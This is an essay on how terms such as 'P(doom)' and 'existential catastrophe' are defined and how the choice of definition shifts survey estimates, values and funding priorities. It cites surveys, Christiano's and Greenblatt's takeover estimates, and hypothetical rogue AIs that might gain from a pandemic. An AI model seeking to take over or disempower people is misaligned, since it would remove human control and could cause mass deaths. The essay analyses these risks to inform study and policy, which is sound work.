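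Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction questions. The results could also be skewed if people who fear AI were keener to take part, since only about 15% of those AI Impacts contacted did so. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5%, but it doesn't show which outcome respondents had in mind when they gave a probability.

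AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project keeps its questions almost identical from year to year. This makes it possible to track changes in opinion, but it also means that the questions still combine extinction with disempowerment.

The 2022 forecasting tournament had separate questions about extinction and about a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, as Grace and colleagues report, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was about 2% among superforecasters and about 12% among AI experts.

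| Group | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 2% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

AI experts and superforecasters both thought a catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction. An AI expert who used "doom" to mean a catastrophe would have sounded about thirty times as worried as a superforecaster who used it to mean extinction. The definition accounts for about a fourfold difference, and real disagreement about AI accounts for the rest. The forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, so the ratios are more useful now than the probabilities themselves.

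In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Their comments show that they understood the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that the future might still be good. A second would not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they now exist were gone. A third asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

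In the 2022 tournament, specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100. We can't attribute the whole difference between that and the summit's 25% to the word "disempowerment", because the summit question wasn't limited to AI, AI had advanced a great deal in between, and different people answered. One critic of the summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views.

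Who is asked can change the estimate more than which definition is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before a public event at Harvard, using a question almost identical to AI Impacts' first one. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The Harvard survey added a note about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, but the researchers who ran it think self-selection probably explains part of the gap.

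"Catastrophic" is no clearer than "doom". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 participants, collected experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm from various AI risks. A chart in Axios gives their estimates as 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information from 2025 to 2030, if companies carry on as they are. It's hard to see how false information could wipe out humanity by 2030, so these experts must have meant something much milder than extinction.

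A small online poll in the effective altruism community asked participants to pick the mildest scenario they would still call "doom", from a range running from enormous suffering to a large but unequal rise in everyone's welfare. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people estimated the probability of mass death from AI, with a median of 15%. The median estimate for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%.

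The organiser inferred that the median P(doom) was 15%, since the typical participant counted only mass death. The poll is far too small to show what most people mean by "doom", and its participants were not typical of the public. The organiser personally gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it, and counted even a gentle AI takeover as doom if it kept humans from settling space. Their P(doom) could therefore be as high as 75%, but would be 15% under the definition most of their readers chose.

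### When doom by deaths is more likely

In Christiano's figures, lost potential is more likely than mass death. The order can also reverse. Let D stand for a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity, and L for the loss of nearly all its potential. Futures in which both happen add equally to the two probabilities, so they cancel out:

P(D) − P(L) = P(D without L) − P(L without D).

Anyone who thinks humanity is more likely to suffer mass death and recover than to lose its potential permanently without mass death will therefore estimate a higher probability of doom under the mass-death definition. Suppose a forecaster has these views about AI in the coming century.

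| | Humanity loses its potential | Humanity keeps its potential |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% die | 2% | 8% |
| Fewer die | 3% | 87% |

A hypothetical forecaster might put the probability of doom at 10% if doom means mass death and 5% if it means lost potential. Many people could hold similar views. Someone might doubt that AIs will ever take over but expect terrorists to use them to design a pathogen. If that person also agreed with Rodriguez that survivors are very unlikely to die out even after 90% of people are killed, and expected them to rebuild, most of the mass-death scenarios they foresee would count as doom only under the mass-death definition.

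Failed AI takeover attempts could have the same effect. Greenblatt notes that they might kill many people, especially if many rogue AIs were active and one of them had something to gain from a pandemic. If people regained control and rebuilt, those deaths would also fall in the right-hand column.

Which definition gives the higher probability also depends on what someone thinks of life under AI rule. A person who expects AIs to take over peacefully and create a wonderful civilisation has little reason to fear a loss of potential, so they could see wars and accidents on the way as the greater danger.

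The lower the death threshold, the more likely a forecaster is to consider doom by deaths more probable than doom by lost potential. If the threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in California's law, almost everyone would rank them that way. If the threshold is extinction, that ranking is nearly impossible. A forecaster who gives extinction a higher probability than lost potential must either expect a worthy successor to humanity or have made a mistake.

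The superforecasters' figures don't show which definition gives the higher probability of doom. They put catastrophe at 2% and extinction at only 0.38%, so most of that 2% must be disasters that leave survivors. If they expected those survivors to recover, and thought a bloodless takeover very unlikely, their probability of mass death would be higher than their probability of lost potential. Christiano's figures are far from giving that result. Even if humanity recovered from all of his non-takeover disasters, his probability of lost potential would still be 37%, so mass death would be more likely only if he gave a disaster killing more than 10% of people a probability above 37%.

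### Naming the event instead

Lists of famous people's P(doom) put estimates for all these meanings in one column. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that definitions of doom vary, but lists Christiano at 46% alongside Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. Christiano's 20% for the death of most people would make him appear to agree with Bengio, while his 11% for deaths from a takeover would put him near the bottom of Hinton's range.

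Some of the other estimates were worded even more vaguely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Amodei's range was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A war that killed a billion people would surely fit Amodei's description, even if humanity recovered within a century. Ranking these people from most to least pessimistic therefore makes little sense.

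A news report can substitute a different event for the one a speaker clearly described. In September 2026, Christiano said there was a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In estimates from 2023, Christiano had treated loss of control and mass death as different events, and gave half of the takeover probability to futures in which most people survived at least ten years.

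One remedy is to replace P(doom) with the probability of a named event, as Christiano did. The organiser of the small poll proposed, more modestly, that anyone who gives a P(doom) should say whether it includes disempowerment. That would clear up the largest ambiguity but leave others, such as the time period. The probability of extinction by 2050 may be much lower than that of extinction at any time, because powerful AI might not arrive until 2045.

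Some recent warnings are clearer about which event they mean. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next ten years. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". His estimate, as reported, has no time period.

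People who give an estimate should also state their assumptions. Christiano gave a 15% chance that AIs built by humans would take over, given the efforts people were likely to make to prevent it. If nobody tried, he thought the chance would be about 50%. One commenter suggested estimating separately the chance of disaster if governments and companies fail to respond adequately and the chance that they do fail. The commenter put the first at over 95% and was reluctant to put a number on the second. With separate estimates, two people could find out whether they disagreed about the technology or about politics. But Christiano doubted that "no effort" described any clear situation, so splitting the estimate this way introduces a vague condition.

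The main argument for keeping the term "P(doom)" is that it is short. When a reader asked for a brief name for the outcome to which Christiano gave 46%, the best suggestion was existential risk "driven by explosive (technological) growth", which few people would use in conversation. A rough probability for a vaguely defined disaster can also be enough to show that someone is seriously worried. Readers don't need an exact definition to see that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts doom at 99.99%, disagrees with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

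Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Naming the event wouldn't make the guesses more accurate, but it would let other people know what was being guessed. Naming works best for events that an observer could recognise, such as the death of more than half of humanity within ten years. The summit attendees' comments show that "permanent disempowerment" still needs a definition. A forecaster could ask instead whether AIs will hold effectively all power by 2100, and separately how good the future would be if they did.

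## The values each definition assumes and the priorities that follow

A death threshold is descriptive because applying it takes only facts about the world. Two people can agree that a disaster killed more than half of humanity within ten years even if they disagree about how bad it was. The potential and expected-value definitions are evaluative, because applying them requires judging some futures to be better than others. Greaves finds that the only purely descriptive definitions of existential catastrophe so far are those that refer to premature extinction.

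Even the concept of extinction may depend on values. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which depends on what we value about humans. If intelligent machines that feel nothing outlive the last person, someone who values human intelligence might think humanity has survived, while someone who values human feeling would think it has ended.

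Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage talk of good and bad, so researchers there might discuss existential risk more readily if its definition avoided value judgments. Greaves would rather keep the concept evaluative and use it to identify particular events, such as AI making a regime permanent, which researchers could then study in neutral terms.

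The choice also affects what people with different values disagree about. Suppose one person thinks extinction would be the worst possible outcome and another thinks it would be no loss. If "existential catastrophe" means extinction, they agree on which events count but disagree about whether those events are bad. If it means an enormous loss of value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about whether extinction is one. Greaves doesn't think either disagreement is clearly easier to discuss. But a forecasting contest is much easier to run if the term means extinction, because the judges only have to decide what happened.

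### What a condition of permanence adds

Greaves's preferred definition is evaluative but includes a descriptive condition, that the loss of expected value must be permanent. She includes it because of the case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering", described earlier, in which a sadist creates and tortures a vast number of people this century.

Suppose humanity's future is worth 100, nearly all of it after 2200, and the victims' suffering is worth −95. Expected value falls from 100 to 5, a 95% loss, which passes a 90% cut-off. But the victims have no descendants, so someone in 2200 who adds up the value of everything still to come gets about 100, the same as without the sadist. After a permanent dictatorship, that total would be 0 in 2200 and in every later century.

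The sadist's harm is also permanent in one sense, because it will always be true that the future, counted from this century, lost most of its value. To exclude the sadist, the condition must therefore require a large loss in the value of the future counted from every later date as well.

Greaves would exclude the sadist's crime because it is unrealistic. A narrower definition keeps attention on the dangers that worry people in practice, which would lower the value of the whole long future. One could narrow it further to catastrophes caused by badly managed technology, but an asteroid that killed everyone would then not count. Each such condition depends on its author's beliefs about which cases matter. Someone whose priority is preventing suffering might regard the sadist's crime as the worst event in history and see no good reason to exclude it.

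### Extinction, tyranny and plague on three views of value

If a definition refers to value, what counts as an existential catastrophe under it depends on what people think is valuable. The table compares three views on three disasters, assuming that the lives people would otherwise have lived are mostly good.

| View | Extinction | A cruel dictatorship that lasts for ever | Half of humanity dies and civilisation recovers |
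|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | An enormous loss | An enormous loss, perhaps worse than extinction | Terrible, but tiny by comparison |
| Person-affecting view | The greatest loss to people now alive | A great loss to people now alive, and to later people if they are miserable | About half as bad as extinction |
| Suffering-first view | Possibly a gain, if it is painless | The greatest loss | Depends on the suffering it causes and on the world that follows |

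On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, most of the loss comes from people who never live. If four billion people each lose half a life and civilisation certainly recovers, the loss from those deaths equals two billion full lives. Even after adding the lives missing from two centuries of smaller populations, the total is less than a millionth of the 10,000 trillion future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate.

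Person-affecting views vary, but on a simple one, people who are never born lose nothing. Suppose eight billion people have 40 good years left on average, or 320 billion years in all. Extinction takes away all 320 billion. A plague that kills half the people takes away 160 billion, and a dictatorship that makes every remaining year half as good does as much harm as the plague.

Later generations complicate the verdict on the dictatorship. A takeover changes whom people meet and when they have children, so almost no one born a few centuries later would otherwise have existed. The regime hasn't made these people worse off unless their lives are so bad that never being born would have been better. Many person-affecting theorists count creating such a life as bad but see no harm in failing to create a happy one. On that view, endless misery is far worse than extinction, but a drab regime under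 which life is still worth living mainly harms the people who remember something better. Greaves is probably right that critics of the total view would still call a world tyranny an existential catastrophe, but only if the tyranny is harsh enough.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. On a simple person-affecting view, all the harm lies in going extinct, which may involve pain, grief and early death, whereas on the total view nearly all of it lies in being extinct, even if the end was gentle.

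One of Greaves's examples, a climate disaster, separates the two views even more sharply. Extreme warming permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any closer. If only a tenth as many people can live at any time, about 90% of the value is lost on the total view, even if each person lives as well as before. On a simple person-affecting view, nothing would be lost if the population shrank through smaller families and nobody suffered.

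Views that put suffering first can imply that extinction would be better than survival. Suppose the future contains 100 units of happiness and 12 of suffering. With equal weights it is worth 88, but if suffering counts ten times as much, it is worth 100 − 120 = −20, and a painless extinction would be an improvement. With 8 units of suffering at the same weighting, the future would be worth 20, and extinction would be a loss. A permanent dictatorship that makes most people miserable is a disaster on either weighting.

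Someone who expects extinction to be a gain can't use it as the benchmark in Greaves's inequality. If they expect this because humans harm animals, Greaves suggests a benchmark that counts only the value of human lives that extinction would destroy.

### Does "potential" contain a hidden vision of the future?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the most influential work on existential risk depends on three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human biology. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that maximises total wellbeing, including that of people who don't yet exist. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. The paper calls this combination the "techno-utopian approach".

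Cremer and Kemp's clearest evidence is Bostrom's requirement of technological maturity. Under that requirement, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these outcomes in the same class. To show that the beliefs behind the definition are unrepresentative, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. They accept that an unrepresentative belief can still be true, but they worry that a small group will decide which risks everybody should run.

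The philosopher Émile Torres is harsher, arguing in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) that humanity's "potential" means subjugating nature, maximising economic productivity, replacing humans with a "posthuman" species and filling the universe with simulated people. Torres believes that people who accept this goal have an excuse to play down any atrocity that leaves it achievable.

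Ord's definition mentions none of these things. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level, which he calls "existential security", and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. In a later version of their work, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that people can't tell whether they have secured their potential before they know what it is. People also can't avoid choosing between values in the meantime. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in overcoming biology will see slower technological progress as a danger, while others will see faster progress as one.

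Cremer and Kemp also find technological assumptions in Ord's examples. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but they ask why it would be one for people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality. On the total view, it would be one because the Earth can support far fewer foragers than farmers. Foragers would also lose many children to diseases that medicine can now treat, which people who aren't transhumanists can object to as well. Both are arguments about value, which the word "potential" doesn't settle.

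The usual reply is that the definition lets everyone supply their own values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord intend "value" to cover anything people care about. An egalitarian can therefore define existential catastrophe as the loss of most of the expected equality, and someone who loves wilderness can count the loss of forests. Greaves likewise allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could qualify.

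Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the institute Bostrom directed, answered Torres in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Balwit argues that transhumanism, space settlement and total utilitarianism are not essential to longtermism, and that "potential" refers concretely to billions of people who would otherwise have fallen in love, laughed at jokes and listened to music. If everyone alive discovered that they were sterile, people who had wanted children would suffer, but Balwit thinks the absence of later generations would also be a loss. A reader with a simple person-affecting view will not count that absence as a loss, so the reply shows only that the value of future people doesn't depend on space settlement or simulations.

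Balwit also accuses Torres of quoting selectively. Bostrom did write that reducing existential risk should be priorities "one, two, three, and four", but he began the sentence with "For standard utilitarians". He also called the breakdown of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind", but then suggested that people should perhaps view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered Balwit's essay passage by passage in *A Harmful Idea* and maintained that it "gets almost everything wrong".

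The critics have a good case against using technological maturity to judge whether the future has gone well. Their case against the expected-value definition is weaker, because that definition works equally well with other values. But no one can use it to classify an outcome without first supplying a set of values, and a researcher may do this without noticing. Cremer and Kemp therefore see one advantage in Bostrom's wording, which is that his values are explicit enough for a reader to identify and reject.

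They propose solving this by dividing the work into four fields. Research on catastrophic risk would estimate the chances of global disasters, and research on extinction risk would estimate how far these and other causes could lead to extinction. "Extinction ethics" would ask how bad extinction would be, and "existential ethics" would ask which kinds of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future. Scientists could then estimate how many people the imagined plague would kill and whether the survivors would die out, without first agreeing on the value of unborn people.

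A permanent dictatorship fits this plan less well. If it kills few people and doesn't make extinction more likely, neither of the two scientific fields covers it. Researchers could still estimate how likely a regime is to last a thousand years, which is a factual matter, but they would need some view of a good society to know which regimes to study. Cremer and Kemp expect the fields to overlap, and suggest starting with dystopias that are bad under most theories of value. That would probably produce much the same list of tyrannies as Ord's.

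### What a death count assumes

Counting deaths doesn't require a view of the distant future, but using the count to decide what matters involves other value judgements, such as that every death matters equally. Suppose that one disease kills 900 million people who had eight years left on average, and another kills 900 million who had fifty. The first takes away 7.2 billion years of life and the second 45 billion, but they are equally catastrophic under a threshold of 10% of the world's population.

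Giving every death equal weight, regardless of age, is a moral position. It is a respectable one, and many people would dislike a definition that counted the deaths of old people for less. Using a threshold that treats a painless death and a slow one alike is also a moral position.

The count also leaves out how the survivors live. A disaster that blinded half of humanity without killing anyone would not meet the threshold, even though one that left 7.1 billion people in good health would. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* addresses illness as well as deaths, and how disasters widen social and economic inequalities. A public-health researcher could add years of illness to the count, but would then have to decide how many years of blindness are as bad as a death.

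Finally, the mass-death definition gives the future no weight, because its threshold doesn't depend on whether civilisation recovers. This comes close to a simple person-affecting view, but that view would also count the great losses a tyrant can inflict on people now alive without killing them.

A definition meant only for sorting events can make these assumptions without being mistaken. They start to affect priorities when a government or charity uses the threshold to decide which disasters are worth preventing.

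### When nobody ceases to exist

Many people object to calling a disaster "existential" if everyone survives it. Greaves has some sympathy with them and writes that the broader concept would ideally have a different name, although one could reply that the existence of a flourishing future is at stake. She keeps the word because earlier writers used it.

The term "existential catastrophe" causes misunderstandings. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of one within a century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. The figure also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

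The lost-potential definition can also make a serious problem sound minor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres found this absurd, given the famines and displacement that scientists expect. Balwit replies that there are three separate questions: whether longtermists care about climate change, whether it could end civilisation, and what to call it. Someone who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't approve of the murder. Balwit is right, but listeners who haven't read the definition will often hear a dismissal. Speakers can avoid this by saying which outcome they mean.

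Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who defend the broad definition, recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that term fits, because everyone understands it. It fits an asteroid that would kill everybody, but not an AI takeover that might leave billions alive, or the summit survey's combined question about extinction and disempowerment. In such cases, "permanent loss of human control" is longer but clearer than "existential catastrophe".

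### Which work comes first

Much of the dispute about definitions is about where money and attention should go. According to Torres, Ord gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, against 1 in 10 for superintelligent machines. A funder who looked only at those figures would consider AI a hundred times more important than climate change, but one worried about the deaths of hundreds of millions would see a much smaller gap.

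The total view can also make tiny changes in probability seem very valuable. Torres quotes a calculation by Greaves and MacAskill in which 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000,000 lives.

On a simple person-affecting view only the eight billion people now alive count, and the same change saves an expected 80 lives.

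To see how the definition affects a choice between projects, consider four that cost the same. The first builds refuges, stocked shelters where a few thousand people could survive almost any disaster. The second improves defences against pandemics, the third sets up safeguards against permanent dictatorship, and the fourth tries to prevent an AI takeover. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each project takes off the probability of a catastrophe.

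| Project | Extinction | More than 10% killed | Lost potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Pandemic defence | 0.01 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Safeguards against dictatorship | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Preventing AI takeover | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

In this example, half of the groups that refuges save go on to rebuild civilisation. Of the pandemics that better defences prevent, 1% would have killed everyone and another 4% would have left survivors who never rebuilt. An AI takeover always destroys humanity's potential. It kills more than 10% of people in 60% of cases and everyone in 25% (Greenblatt's estimate for extinction).

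Refuges rank second if the aim is to prevent extinction, but they are useless for keeping deaths below 10%, because saving a few thousand people makes no difference to a toll in the billions. Pandemic defence ranks third for preventing extinction and first for keeping deaths below 10%. Safeguards against dictatorship prevent no catastrophe under either of these definitions, but they rank second if the aim is to protect humanity's potential.

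Work on AI takeover ranks first or second in every column. A takeover could kill everyone, kill many people, or leave people alive but powerless, so preventing one helps under each definition. Greenblatt likewise thinks the expected death toll of a takeover should change few decisions.

The definition matters more for the choice between kinds of AI work. Training AIs to care slightly about human survival might prevent billions of deaths after a takeover, but people would still lose control of the future. Someone who counts deaths could rank this work very highly, while someone who wants to protect human potential would usually prefer work on preventing the takeover. The exception would be if the AIs' concern for people also led them to create a good future.

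A permanent ban on advanced AI also counts differently under the two definitions. A ban that worked would prevent deaths and extinction from AI. But under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, a ban that stopped humanity from ever reaching technological maturity would itself be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp criticise *The Precipice* for recommending research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping development, and think an attachment to technological progress may be part of the reason. A twenty-year pause should be much less divisive, because it would use up very little of a future that might last a billion years.

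Disagreement about the facts can change the ranking as much as the choice of definition does. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Dividing the table's figures for AI work by eight would put refuges first for preventing extinction and safeguards against dictatorship first for protecting potential. Pandemic defence would still come first for preventing mass death.

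Counting only catastrophes can also mislead a funder. In the table, pandemic defence lowers the probability of lost potential by 0.05 points, but that figure excludes pandemics from which civilisation recovers to a somewhat worse future. If each of those reduces the future's value by 10%, the average loss per pandemic is 14.5%, by the same calculation as before. Lowering the probability of a pandemic by one percentage point then preserves about 0.145% of the future's expected value, not far below the 0.2% preserved by safeguards against dictatorship.

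Ord allows for such effects by calling some disasters "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Cremer and Kemp don't think anyone understands societies well enough to separate risk factors from direct causes. They would ask how much each hazard adds to the overall chance of extinction or catastrophe, including through wars and failures of other systems. Balwit adds that funders should consider how many people already work on a problem and how easily more work could solve it, so a project that ranks second on importance might still deserve the next million dollars.

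The table also treats the projects as independent, although one can undermine another. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological disasters might require extreme surveillance and policing, and Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Suppose a surveillance programme prevented as many pandemics as the defences in the table but raised the probability of a permanent dictatorship by 0.1 points. It would still be the best project for preventing mass death, but it would increase the overall risk to humanity's potential, since it would prevent 0.05 points and add 0.1.

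Such a programme might not even save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study that found higher death tolls from natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. Other differences between those governments might explain the result, and it may not apply to pandemics. But if emergency powers do increase deaths, a funder who cares only about deaths also has a reason to prefer vaccines and clean air to mass surveillance.
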